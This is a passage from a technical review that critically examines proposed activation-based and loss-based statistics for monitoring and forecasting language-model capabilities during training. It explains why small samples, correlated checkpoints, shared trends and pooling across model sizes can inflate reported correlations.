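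$$\mathrm{MUI}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_{t\in T}N(t)\big|}{N_{\text{total}}},$$

where $N(t)$ is the set of neurons that made the cut at any token of the answer to task $t$. A neuron counts once, however many tasks it helps with. MUI therefore grows as researchers add tasks, and values from test sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to eight models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, using six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and reasoning. With MUI and the performance score $P$ both in percent, they obtained

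$$\mathrm{MUI}=-3.534\,\ln P+26.049.$$

On the fitted curve, MUI falls by about 2.4 percentage points each time the score doubles. At a perfect score the curve gives 9.77%, which the paper suggests may be close to the lowest utilisation a model can reach. The paper calls this relationship the Utility Law, which is a strong name for a curve with two constants fitted to eight data points, four of them from models in the Llama family, three from Qwen and one from Gemma. It gives no correlation coefficient or interval with the curve, though it mentions a preliminary average correlation of 0.78 for other ways of identifying the active neurons.

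The published scores are detailed enough to calculate MUI for nine models on individual benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation between MUI and $\ln P$ is about −0.87. Without the two weakest models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, it is about −0.50. Those two scored 12% and 26%, while the other seven scored between 59% and 87%, so much of the correlation comes from the contrast between two old models and newer ones, which differ in many ways besides ability. On MATH, a harder set, the correlation for all nine models is about −0.65.

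Cao and colleagues also tested whether MUI helps rank models. They ranked the nine models by hand as a reference, then compared that ranking with one by $P/\sqrt{\mathrm{MUI}}$ and one by performance alone. The combined measure agreed slightly better with the reference, with an average rank correlation of 0.894 against 0.864. It did better on three benchmarks, worse on two and equally well on one. The comparison is also circular, because they used their own plot of MUI against performance to help draw up the reference ranking.

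### The index as a training diagnostic

For monitoring, Cao and colleagues combine the direction of the score with the direction of MUI:

| | MUI falls | MUI rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Score rises** | "Evolving": ability improves broadly | "Accumulating": one ability improves, or training is unfinished |
| **Score falls** | "Collapsing": ability breaks down generally | "Coarsening": the model loses this ability as it specialises in another |

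They advise developers to keep training a model that is accumulating, rebalance the data if some tasks are coarsening, and stop if the model is collapsing.

The pretraining evidence comes from five checkpoints of one OLMo-2-7B run, between 0.5 trillion and 4 trillion tokens. MUI and performance rose together until about 3 trillion tokens, after which MUI fell while performance continued to improve. For most of this run, better checkpoints used more neurons, the opposite of the relationship across models. Cao and colleagues also warn that a rise in MUI may indicate a decline in abilities outside the test set, a warning that would have applied to most of the OLMo run.

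In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the index to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. They compared 13 public models and followed checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. MUI again rose and then fell during training, at different times for different tasks. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, it was still rising at 5 trillion tokens, and they suggest the model may have needed more coding data. But they also report that DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which received extra training on code, has a higher MUI on MBPP than DeepSeek-V2 (6.3% against 4.9%). A rising MUI on coding tasks can therefore accompany plenty of coding data as well as a shortage of it. Training a second OLMoE with more code would test their suggestion.

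MUI also saves no compute as a monitor, because calculating it requires the model's answers to the benchmark, which could be scored directly. It is therefore useful only if it adds information beyond the score. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the test questions of GSM8K and MATH to imitate a model that had seen the test in advance. MUI fell on two unrelated benchmarks, but so did the scores on those benchmarks, which would have been enough to signal a problem.

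The effort analogy also does not seem to hold within a single model. Cao and colleagues found no significant difference in MUI between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correct and incorrect answers, so lower "effort" was not significantly associated with correct answers. They take the result as reassurance that wrong answers don't distort the index.

### Three phases and what models learn in them

Li and colleagues describe three phases of training. Effective rank falls during the warmup phase, rises during the entropy-seeking phase and falls again during the compression-seeking phase. They argue that the model memorises short stretches of text in the second phase and learns to use longer context in the third.

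They measured memorisation as the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and those of an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, this correlation peaked towards the end of the entropy-seeking phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a fact itself, rose mostly in the compression-seeking phase.

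The evidence is a match in timing, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Effective rank and SciQ accuracy rise together in the second phase but move in opposite directions in the third. A single correlation coefficient would not summarise the relationship well, because its value depends on how many checkpoints fall in each phase.

The five Pythia sizes also provide less evidence than five unrelated runs would, because they share a data order. Li and colleagues could not retrain the models with other random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), so their error bars show how the results vary with the input text but not how much the phases would shift in another run.

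Li and colleagues explain the phases using a tiny linear classifier, which went through all three when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. If either condition was missing, the rank grew and then levelled off. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the activation vector. But the classifier went through the phases with no trivia to recall and no long context to use. If the phases result from the loss function and token frequencies, they could appear at the same points in training whether or not a model was acquiring a particular skill, and TriviaQA accuracy might rise in the third phase only because both come late.

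Li and colleagues also kept only the ten strongest directions in the activations, which cut Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ from 84% to 23%, about chance for four options. Removing the strongest directions instead made little difference, so the information needed for the task was spread over many weaker directions. They use this result to justify measures that cover the whole spectrum. It is also a reason to be wary of the participation ratio, which the largest eigenvalues dominate.

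In one published sequence of 8-billion-parameter Tülu models, whether the rank rose or fell after pretraining depended on the training method. It rose during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, and during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. That fall coincided with the model solving more problems from one competition set when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256.

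### Profiling eight models

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes each model by three numbers, computed on 100 ordinary instructions. Two are the effective rank and participation ratio of the last layer's activations, each divided by its maximum. The third is the entropy floor, the lowest average uncertainty about the next token that the model reaches as it processes more of the text. The entropy floor is computed from the model's output probabilities, so it is a behavioural measurement that takes little compute.

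Chakraborty and colleagues tested five Qwen models, two Llama models and one Mistral model, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the three numbers with scores on three benchmarks, and the nine correlations ranged from −0.75 to −0.32. Only the correlation between entropy and a set of difficult reasoning tasks was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.03, not adjusted for the other eight tests).

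They then designed two tasks to match the measurements. The first required models to resolve ambiguous sentences, and accuracy on it had a correlation of −0.79 with the entropy floor. This correlation strengthened as the models processed more text before the measurement, from −0.44 with schedules reaching 100 tokens to −0.60 with 200 and −0.87 with 500. The second task was to continue sequences of symbols, and accuracy on it had correlations of −0.79 with participation ratio and −0.71 with effective rank.

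Model size could account for much of the correlation between entropy and capability. The entropy floor had a correlation of −0.85 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and larger models generally do better on tests. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark Chakraborty and colleagues did not design, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.80, but it weakened to −0.29 (p = 0.48) when they controlled for size.

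### Forecasting the effect of fine-tuning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, try to forecast how much fine-tuning on one subject will change performance on others. Their transferability score uses an autoencoder trained on the original model, and they compute it in two steps:

1. They put two worked examples from the fine-tuning data in front of the model's prompts and record which 100 features change most. These stand in for the features that fine-tuning would change.
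2. They measure how active those features are on questions from another subject. In a second version, they measure how much the features change when worked examples from that subject come first.

The shortcut in the first step worked fairly well. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 chosen features were among the 100 that changed most during actual fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this fine-tuning with a Llama and a Gemma model, and compared the scores with changes in accuracy on subjects in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The correlations exceeded 0.6 for the first version of the score and 0.75 for the second. Fine-tuning Qwen on code and on health conversations instead gave correlations of 0.77 and 0.71.

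Each data point is a subject, and the subjects are less independent than they appear. Engineering had the largest drop in all three models, between 9% and 12%, while the next largest drops were between 4% and 6%. One unusual subject could therefore pull the correlation upwards in every model. Zhang and colleagues also used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, at most eight of the 14, and leaving out the middle of a distribution inflates a correlation. If the correlation over all 14 subjects were 0.5, keeping only the four largest and four smallest changes would raise it to about 0.6.

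The score predicts the size of a change but not its direction, which mattered little here because nearly every subject got worse. It predicted the effects of reinforcement learning poorly, and there the features selected in advance overlapped less with those that changed. Using the features that did change restored a strong correlation, but finding them requires the trained model. Even so, this is the only one of the four approaches that predicts changes before training. To be useful, it has to improve on a trial run, and fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 817 examples takes little compute.

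| Approach | Reported association | One data point | Independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUI across models (Cao and colleagues) | Fitted curve without a coefficient | A model | 8 models from three families |
| MUI during pretraining (Cao and colleagues; Ying and colleagues) | Rises with performance, then falls | A checkpoint | 1 OLMo-2 run and 1 OLMoE run |
| Geometric phases and learning (Li and colleagues) | Match in timing | A checkpoint | 5 Pythia runs with shared data order |
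| Latent profiling (Chakraborty and colleagues) | −0.75 to −0.32 on benchmarks | A model | 8 models from three families |
| Transferability score (Zhang and colleagues) | Above 0.6 or 0.75, by version | A subject | 3 models on one dataset, and 1 of them on two more |

### What eight points can establish

A correlation $r$ from a small sample is a rough estimate. The usual way to put an interval around it is Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

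$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

Suppose eight independent models give a correlation of $r=0.9$ between the statistic and capability. Fisher's transformation gives $z=1.47$, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt5=0.447$. The 95% confidence interval for $z$ runs from 0.60 to 2.35, which converts back to correlations of 0.53 and 0.98. At those two correlations, the statistic would account for 28% and 96% of the variation in capability.

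| Observed correlation | 6 cases | 8 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.41 to 0.95 | −0.18 to 0.92 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.03 to 0.98 | 0.22 to 0.96 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

With six cases, even a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with no relationship. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they assume that the models are independent draws from some population, and five Qwen models with similar training data are not independent.

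A small error bar on a correlation may not include the uncertainty that comes from having few subjects. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 ± 0.01 for code, where 0.01 is the variation among repetitions of the experiment on the same subjects. If the correlation covered all 14 subjects, and they were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.40 to 0.92. With eight independent subjects, it would run from 0.14 to 0.96.

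Small samples also exaggerate the correlations that reach significance. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.4, most studies of this size will find nothing significant, and the rest will report at least 0.71. Someone who reads only the significant results will conclude that the relationship is strong.

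### Trying many statistics

The 5% level allows one false positive in 20 tests of relationships that don't exist. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated statistics, none of which has anything to do with capability, the chance of at least one significant correlation is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

A researcher can easily run 20 tests without noticing. Measuring effective rank at each of 32 layers already gives 32 statistics, and the researcher may also choose among benchmarks, prompts and formulas. Neighbouring layers give similar values, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than for 32 independent tests, but it is still well above 5%. For the nine benchmark correlations that Chakraborty and colleagues calculated, that chance would be 37% if the tests were independent. One significant result in nine is therefore weak evidence, although all nine correlations are negative, which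 may reflect something real, such as model size.

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0025. With eight models, that requires a correlation of about 0.90, so most relationships of practical interest would miss the threshold. Researchers can avoid the correction by choosing one statistic, layer and benchmark before looking at the results.

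### Why more checkpoints add little

A single training run can supply 154 checkpoints, but these may still amount to a small sample because neighbouring checkpoints are far from independent. With $r=0.9$, the confidence interval would be 0.87 to 0.93 only if all 154 observations were independent.

*Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) defines the effective length of a pair of series as the number of independent observations that would estimate their correlation equally well. A common approximation applies when each value depends on the one before it plus some random noise:

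$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the lag-one correlations of the two series, that is, the correlation between each value and the next. If both are 0.95, then $ab=0.9025$ and

$$n_{\text{eff}}=154\times\frac{0.0975}{1.9025}\approx 7.9.$$

The 154 checkpoints carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval for $r=0.9$ widens again, to 0.53–0.98. If both lag-one correlations are 0.99, the effective number is 1.5, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help much, because it makes neighbouring checkpoints more alike.

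The formula requires accurate values of $a$ and $b$. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024), a paper on physiological signals, notes that this dependence is hard to estimate from only one pair of smooth series. An activation statistic and a benchmark score from one pretraining run are such a pair.

### Trends

The effective sample size is a sensible correction only if each series keeps returning to a stable average, but most quantities drift over a training run.

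In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 between the share of English marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both had declined for decades, for separate reasons. In 1974 the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold tested pairs of unrelated random walks for a relationship at the 5% level, and about three-quarters of the tests came out significant. A random walk is a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step.

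The correlation between two unrelated random walks typically has a magnitude near 0.5 however long the walks are, so collecting more data does not remove it. A walk that has risen tends to stay high, so its history amounts to one or two large movements, and the large movements of two walks will either match or oppose each other.

Steady trends have the same effect. Suppose that an activation statistic and a test score both climb in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a run, each with its own random error of standard deviation 0.1. The climb contributes a variance of $1/12$ to each series and the error contributes $1/100$, so the correlation will be about

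$$\frac{1/12}{1/12+1/100}\approx 0.89.$$

The two have nothing in common except that both increase over the run. The step counter would correlate even more strongly with the score, at about 0.94, because it has no random error.

### Pooling models of different sizes

Combining several runs looks like a remedy, but pooling all their checkpoints in one calculation can produce a correlation that no single run has. In this invented example, accuracy rises in both models while effective rank falls:

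| | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: rank, accuracy | 60, 20% | 50, 25% | 40, 30% |
| Large model: rank, accuracy | 160, 50% | 150, 55% | 140, 60% |

The correlation between rank and accuracy is exactly −1 within each model, but it is +0.91 across all six checkpoints because the larger model has both higher rank and higher accuracy. A team that relied on the pooled correlation would take a falling rank as a sign of trouble even though accuracy was rising.

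MUI shows a similar reversal in real data. Finished models that perform better tend to have lower MUI, but MUI mostly rose during the OLMo-2 training run. The Utility Law, which describes the trend across finished models, is therefore a poor guide to monitoring a single run.

Pooling can also create a correlation where none exists within any run. If larger models have lower entropy and also answer more questions correctly, entropy will predict accuracy across sizes even if it is uninformative among models of the same size. The TruthfulQA result would fit this explanation, since the correlation weakens from −0.80 to −0.29 after controlling for size. But with only eight models, the confidence interval around −0.29 runs from roughly −0.86 to 0.59, which is too wide to tell whether entropy matters beyond size.

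### Remedies and their costs

**Differencing** means correlating the changes between checkpoints instead of the values. It removes a steady trend and needs no new training, but it makes noise larger relative to the signal. If each benchmark score has a random error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has an error of 2.8 points, while a model that gains 30 points over 154 checkpoints gains only 0.2 points per interval. Noise this large can easily hide a real relationship. Differencing over longer intervals reduces the problem but leaves fewer data points. Differencing can also miss a statistic that changes well before the score does, unless the researcher compares the changes at several delays, which requires more tests.

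**Controlling for training step and loss** directly tests whether the statistic predicts capability beyond what step and loss already predict, and it also needs no new training. But step, loss and the statistic are often so closely correlated within a run that their separate contributions can't be estimated. A linear control for step also leaves any curvature in the trends, which can still produce a correlation between the statistic and capability, just as the original trends can.

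**Permutation tests** compare the observed correlation with those from shuffled data. Shuffling individual checkpoints makes almost any result look significant, because it destroys the smoothness that causes false correlations. A better test pairs the statistic from one run with the scores from another. If mismatched runs correlate as strongly as matched ones, the correlation reflects something all runs share, such as a trend. With three runs there are only 6 pairings, so the p-value can't fall below 0.17. Four runs give 24 pairings and a minimum p-value of 0.04.

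**Resampling whole runs** gives an interval for the correlation that accounts for the dependence among checkpoints. The researcher repeatedly draws runs at random with replacement, keeps all of each run's checkpoints together, and recalculates the correlation. This takes little compute but needs a reasonable number of runs. With three runs, only 10 different samples are possible, so the interval would be of little use.

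**Repeated seeds** supply the missing runs, but each seed requires training a model in full. This is impractical for large models but feasible for small ones. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models with varied settings. Changing only the seed shows how much a result varies under one recipe, but not whether it holds when the data, model size or learning rate changes.

Testing on **held-out runs** guards against bias from all the choices a researcher makes. The researcher chooses the statistic, layer, formula and threshold using some runs, then tests them once on runs that played no part in the choice. This leaves fewer runs for developing the method, and a second attempt on the same held-out runs no longer counts as a clean test.

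### Measuring the noise between reruns

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) use repeated seeds to ask how different two models' activations must be before the difference exceeds what a second run of the same training would produce.

They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B and an autoencoder trained on the original model. For each pair of features, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, they measured how strongly the two were active together on 500 pieces of text, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The displacement between two models with lists $E$ and $E'$ is

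$$D=1-\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E\cup E'|}.$$

SFT on 900 examples of calling software functions moved the model by 0.057 to 0.062, changing about 300 of the 10,000 pairs. Two fine-tuned models that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, a difference of about 180 pairs. Someone who compared the original with only one fine-tuned model would attribute all 300 changes to the training data, even though a different seed alone changes more than half as many pairs.

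The effect of fine-tuning still stood out clearly. The original model was further from every fine-tuned one than any two of those were from each other. In terms of similarity, the gap was 17.8 standard deviations, which would normally suggest a vanishingly small p-value. Chen and colleagues prove that it doesn't. If fine-tuning had no effect beyond the noise, the original would be like one more rerun, and the chance that it would be the odd one out among $k+1$ models is at most

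$$p\le\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With four reruns, this argument therefore can't give a p-value below 0.2, however large the gap. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later ran 20, and the original was the odd one out again, which gives 1/21, or just under 0.05. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, because it treats the original as another rerun even though all the reruns started from it.

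Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 training steps, four models trained with DPO had moved by 0.032 to 0.036, and this range did not overlap with the range for the four SFT models. If the recipes made no difference, the probability of the two ranges not overlapping would be at most $2\cdot4!\,4!/8!=1/35$, or about 0.03. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for DPO, so the difference may not come from the training method.

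The reruns also exposed a false trend. In their first analysis, 0, 2 and then 4 out of four DPO models fell outside the noise range after 12, 29 and 60 training steps, which they interpreted as a growing effect. But they had built the original model's list of pairs on a different type of GPU from most of the others, and that alone could shift a list by about as much as a change of seed. When they rebuilt everything on one type of GPU, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim.

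Another check was to compute each statistic on the original model. In the trained models, a few features received a very large share of the connections, but the original model already had this concentration, with 1% of its active features receiving 43% of the total weight. Someone who looked only at the trained models could have mistaken it for an effect of reinforcement learning.

Displacement in five models trained with reinforcement learning stayed within the noise range, yet accuracy on the training task had improved by more than chance would explain. SFT moved the activations much further, but its gain on the same 100 test questions was too small to distinguish from zero. Chen and colleagues don't conclude that displacement is unrelated to learning, because they measured accuracy on function-calling tasks and displacement on general text. When they tried to measure displacement on the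 tasks themselves, the method could not detect even the effect of SFT.

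## Controlled experiments in which the moment of learning is known

In a large pretraining run, it is hard to tell when a model learned something, and therefore whether a statistic changed first. This is easier with small models trained on artificial tasks. Researchers can test them every hundred steps, note when each ability appears, and check how the activations changed beforehand. They can also train versions that never learn the task and use them to measure how often an early-warning signal gives a false alarm.

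### Grokking and the local learning coefficient

Many of these experiments study grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones. The standard task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. A small model soon answers every training question correctly, but its accuracy on new questions stays low and then rises abruptly, often thousands of steps later. By then the training loss has been low for a long time, so it is little help in predicting when the rise will come.

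*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) showed that grokking is less abrupt inside the model than the jump in accuracy suggests. A model that has grokked modular addition represents numbers as angles on a circle, which turns adding numbers into adding angles. Nanda and colleagues tracked this structure during training and found that it grew before accuracy on new questions improved. Their measures are convincing because they track the mechanism that produces the answers. But the researchers could design these measures only after working out how the finished model did the task, and nobody has such an account for most abilities.

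The local learning coefficient doesn't require one. It describes how much room there is around the current weights for changes that barely raise the loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, roughly,

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. With a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2$, the loss stays below 0.0001 over an interval 0.02 wide, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. With loss $w^4$ the interval is 0.2 wide and $\lambda$ is 1/4, so a flatter minimum has a lower coefficient. Real networks have far too many weights for anyone to measure the volume directly. Billa instead took 500 noisy steps from each checkpoint, with a penalty that kept the weights close to where they started, and measured how much the loss rose on average.

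Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to divide the training of transformers into stages. According to Billa, they found that it changed before behaviour did. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes their detection of stages as retrospective. Both descriptions can be right, since the coefficient may change before behaviour does, but in a way that can be recognised only once the whole curve is available.

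### Twenty-four abilities in five models

Billa compared the coefficient with four other statistics in models trained on eight tasks at once. The tasks were copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a string of bits, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, such as sorting three, five or eight numbers. Billa trained models of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on all 24 combinations of task and difficulty together. Every model learned all 24, which gave 120 cases in which the moment of learning was known.

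Billa estimates that there are about 40 independent observations, because the levels of a task resemble one another. The true number may be lower, because all 24 abilities of a model share one training run and a quirk of that run could affect all of them.

The dates are also less exact than they look. Billa's 10% accuracy threshold assumes that random output would almost never be correct, but parity questions have only two possible answers. A model that had learned only to answer "ODD" or "EVEN" would get about half of them right. Some of the early dates may therefore show when the model learned the answer format, although the smallest model's date for 8-bit parity, step 19,000, doesn't fit this explanation. The dates for hard tasks are more reliable because they depend little on the threshold.

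Billa calls copying, reversing, comparison and parity easy because models nearly always learned them within the first 1,000 steps. The other four tasks usually took thousands of steps, and the largest multiplications took at least 40,000.

Billa measured effective rank separately on each task's questions. It fell steeply during the first 200 steps and then partly recovered. For modular arithmetic, the lowest value averaged 2.12 and hardly varied with model size. Billa suggests that this is the minimum the task needs, since a circle fits in two dimensions. However, the models reached that value thousands of steps before they could do the harder levels, so the low rank can't simply reflect the finished solution. Rank also varied by layer. At the low point, the 1.8-million-parameter model had a rank of 8.2 in its first layer and 1.7 in its last.

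Billa then asked how often each statistic moved before accuracy did:

| Statistic | What it describes | Moved first |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of activations | Spread of the activations on a task | 86% |
| Effective rank of the Fisher matrix | Spread of the gradients for individual examples | About 62% |
| Rank of the gradient covariance | Variety of gradients across batches | About 50% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Steepest curvature of the loss | 17% |
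| Local learning coefficient | Room around the current weights | 0 of 24 |

Effective rank took the least compute of the five and most often gave an early signal, with a median lead of about 700 steps. But the 86% applies only to the smallest model. The next three sizes had rates of 87.5%, 37.5% and 25%, and Billa gives no rate for the largest. Bigger models learned the easy tasks during the initial collapse in rank, so neither change clearly came first. For hard tasks alone, the rates for the four sizes were 100%, 100%, 75% and 75%. The figures for the fourth size don't quite agree, because an early signal on three of the four hard tasks would make the rate over all eight tasks at least 37.5%, not 25%.

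The local learning coefficient changed in step with accuracy for 23 of the 24 abilities, and after accuracy for the other. This makes it a good way to confirm that a model has learned something, but not to predict that it will. Billa appears to have computed it only for the smallest model. The compute budget also lists the Hessian and gradient-covariance calculations only under Pythia, so the five rates in the table may not come from the same runs.

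### What rate chance would produce

To decide which of two series moved first, Billa correlated changes in the statistic $s$ with changes in accuracy $a$ at different delays:

$$r(k)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\Delta s_t,\ \Delta a_{t+k}\big),\qquad k=-20,\dots,20.$$

Here $t$ counts checkpoints, and a precursor is a statistic whose strongest correlation falls at a positive $k$ and passes Billa's threshold of 0.3.

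Of the 41 possible delays, 20 count as a lead, so the statistic would seem to lead 49% of the time if the strongest correlation fell on a delay at random. The 0.3 threshold should lower this figure, and for pure noise over some 200 checkpoints it would lower it nearly to zero. But accuracy on a task mostly changes within a short stretch, so a handful of checkpoints largely determines the correlation, and 0.3 is much easier to reach than it would be with pure noise. The true chance rate lies somewhere between zero and 49%, and Billa doesn't estimate it.

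If the rate expected by chance were near 49%, the rates for the Fisher matrix and the gradient covariance would be unremarkable. Effective rank would still stand out on hard tasks, where it led in 14 of 16 cases across four model sizes. If the cases were independent, a result at least that good would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. But the 16 cases come from only four training runs, and a single cause could make effective rank lead on every task in a run.

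One such reason is that accuracy responds late. A model that sorts eight numbers has to get every digit right. If it gets each digit right 75% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will sort only 10% of the lists correctly. Almost any measure that registers partial progress will therefore move before accuracy does. Billa also recorded one such measure, the probability of the correct answer, but the main comparison uses accuracy to date learning. For anyone who could monitor that probability instead, it matters more whether effective rank also moves before the probability does.

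An easy check would be to compare the rank for one task with the accuracy for another. If the rank on addition questions leads accuracy on sorting as often as it leads accuracy on addition, it reflects a change in the whole model and can't be used to predict which ability the model is about to learn.

The lead times are also imprecise, because Billa saved checkpoints every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 steps up to 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. A lead of 700 steps spans seven checkpoints before step 10,000, but only one or two between steps 10,000 and 50,000.

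### Why predicting the order was not a forecast

Billa tested whether effective rank could predict which ability a model would learn next by comparing each task's lowest effective rank very early in training with the order in which the tasks were learned. The rank correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across the five model sizes, so effective rank seems to forecast the order even this early.

Billa then counted how often the statistic put a pair of tasks in the right order, where guessing would score 50%. It was right for 88% of pairs with one easy and one hard task, and for 78% of pairs of hard tasks, mostly because sorting was clearly the easiest of the hard tasks and multiplication the hardest. For pairs of easy tasks, it was right only 27% of the time.

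Most of the correlation therefore comes from separating easy tasks from hard ones, which anyone could do by reading the task descriptions. Suppose a forecaster knows only which four tasks are easy and which four are hard, and guesses the order within each group. The average rank correlation will be

$$\frac{4}{5.25}\approx 0.76,$$

because the eight ranks have a variance of 5.25 and the difference between the two groups accounts for 4 of it. Billa's correlations lie on both sides of this figure.

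The 27% for easy tasks may be partly due to ties. In the largest model, all four easy tasks reached the threshold at step 200 on the middle level, so there was no order to predict.

Pairs of tasks whose learning order changes with model size are the best test of early rank, because knowing the tasks' usual difficulty doesn't help. The smallest model learned the hardest level of addition at step 12,000 and of modular arithmetic at step 16,000. In the next size up, these two steps were reversed. For pairs like this, early rank predicted the direction of the swap only 26% of the time. The minimum rank averaged 3.93 for addition and 2.12 for modular arithmetic and varied little between sizes, so it would tend to give the same order in both models.

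Billa also tried 13 measures as event detectors, including the timing of the collapse and the speed of the recovery. None gave advance notice in more than 69% of cases across all sizes, so Billa presents the study as a description of how abilities emerge, "not a prediction tool".

### The missing warning on Pythia

Billa repeated the analysis on three Pythia models, with seven sets of inputs for abilities such as subject–verb agreement, arithmetic and recalling facts. Effective rank again collapsed early and partly recovered, and the seven sets fell in the same order of effective rank in both smaller models. However, rank did not give the same advance warning for individual tasks. In Pythia-160M it tended to change after behaviour did, and in Pythia-410M the results were inconsistent. Pythia-2.8B improved suddenly at arithmetic around step 65,000, but its rank on arithmetic questions showed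 no distinctive change at that point.

Billa's explanation is that the small models trained on the same kinds of question used to compute the statistic, so each task shaped its own activations. Pythia learned from ordinary text, in which many abilities develop together without clear boundaries between tasks. If this is right, the warning will be missing from most real pretraining runs, even with better measurement.

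The measurements may instead have been too noisy. Billa acknowledges that the Pythia sets were small. Billa also used only 17 checkpoints of the largest model, and such wide spacing could hide a short lead. Recomputing the rank in the small models with only 16 or 30 examples per task would test the noise explanation without any new training. If the early signal disappeared there too, the Pythia result would be weak evidence about natural text.

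### Why some transitions give advance signs

Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer approached early warning from the theory of phase transitions, such as the freezing of water or the loss of magnetism in heated iron. They describe training as movement over a landscape whose height $F$ combines the loss with a term that favours broad regions. The model tends to move downhill. If it is a small distance $\delta$ from the bottom of a valley with curvature $k$, then

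$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=-k\,\delta,\qquad \delta(t)=\delta(0)\,e^{-kt}.$$

The time it takes to settle back after a disturbance and the variance of its position under continual random noise are both proportional to $1/k$.

In a second-order transition, the valley flattens gradually until it no longer holds the model in place. If the curvature falls to a quarter of its former value, the model takes four times as long to recover from a disturbance, and the variance quadruples. Both changes are observable before the transition. Ecologists and climate scientists look for the same signs ahead of tipping points.

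In a first-order transition, there is a second, deeper valley elsewhere, and the first stays steep until the model leaves it. Recovery time and variance therefore don't change beforehand, so they can't be used to predict the transition. A transition that begins with a small seed, as a crystal does, is a partial exception, because the seed can be detected before it has spread, even though it can't be predicted. Something similar may happen in a network when training finds a narrow valley that leads downhill. The model has already begun to change at that point, but the new ability doesn't work yet.

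A monitor that shows no change is therefore weak evidence that no transition is near, because some transitions give no advance sign. For an ability nobody has seen a model learn before, there is no way to know whether the transition will give a sign. The theory is also partly an analogy, because a network in training is not in thermal equilibrium.

The statistic that Hennick and Corlouer derive from this theory uses losses, not activations. They choose $n$ examples, called the probe set, and record the loss $\ell_i$ on each one at regular intervals. Over a sliding window of recent training steps, they compute how the losses vary together:

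$$C_{ij}=\mathrm{cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j).$$

They call this matrix the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, after a similar object in quantum physics. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$:

$$\mathrm{SHC}=\frac1n\sum_{k}\big(\lambda_k-\bar\lambda\big)^2.$$

For two examples whose losses have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the eigenvalues are $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$, and the heat capacity is $\rho^2$. It is 0 if the losses fluctuate independently and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The idea is that a new ability affects many examples at once, so their losses should begin to move together before the average loss falls much. The calculation requires only forward passes on the probe set and simple algebra.

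If every loss in the window is falling steadily, the losses will be correlated even though the model is not learning any new kind of thing. Doubling the size of all the fluctuations multiplies the eigenvalues by 4 and the heat capacity by 16, so a higher learning rate could also look like an approaching transition.

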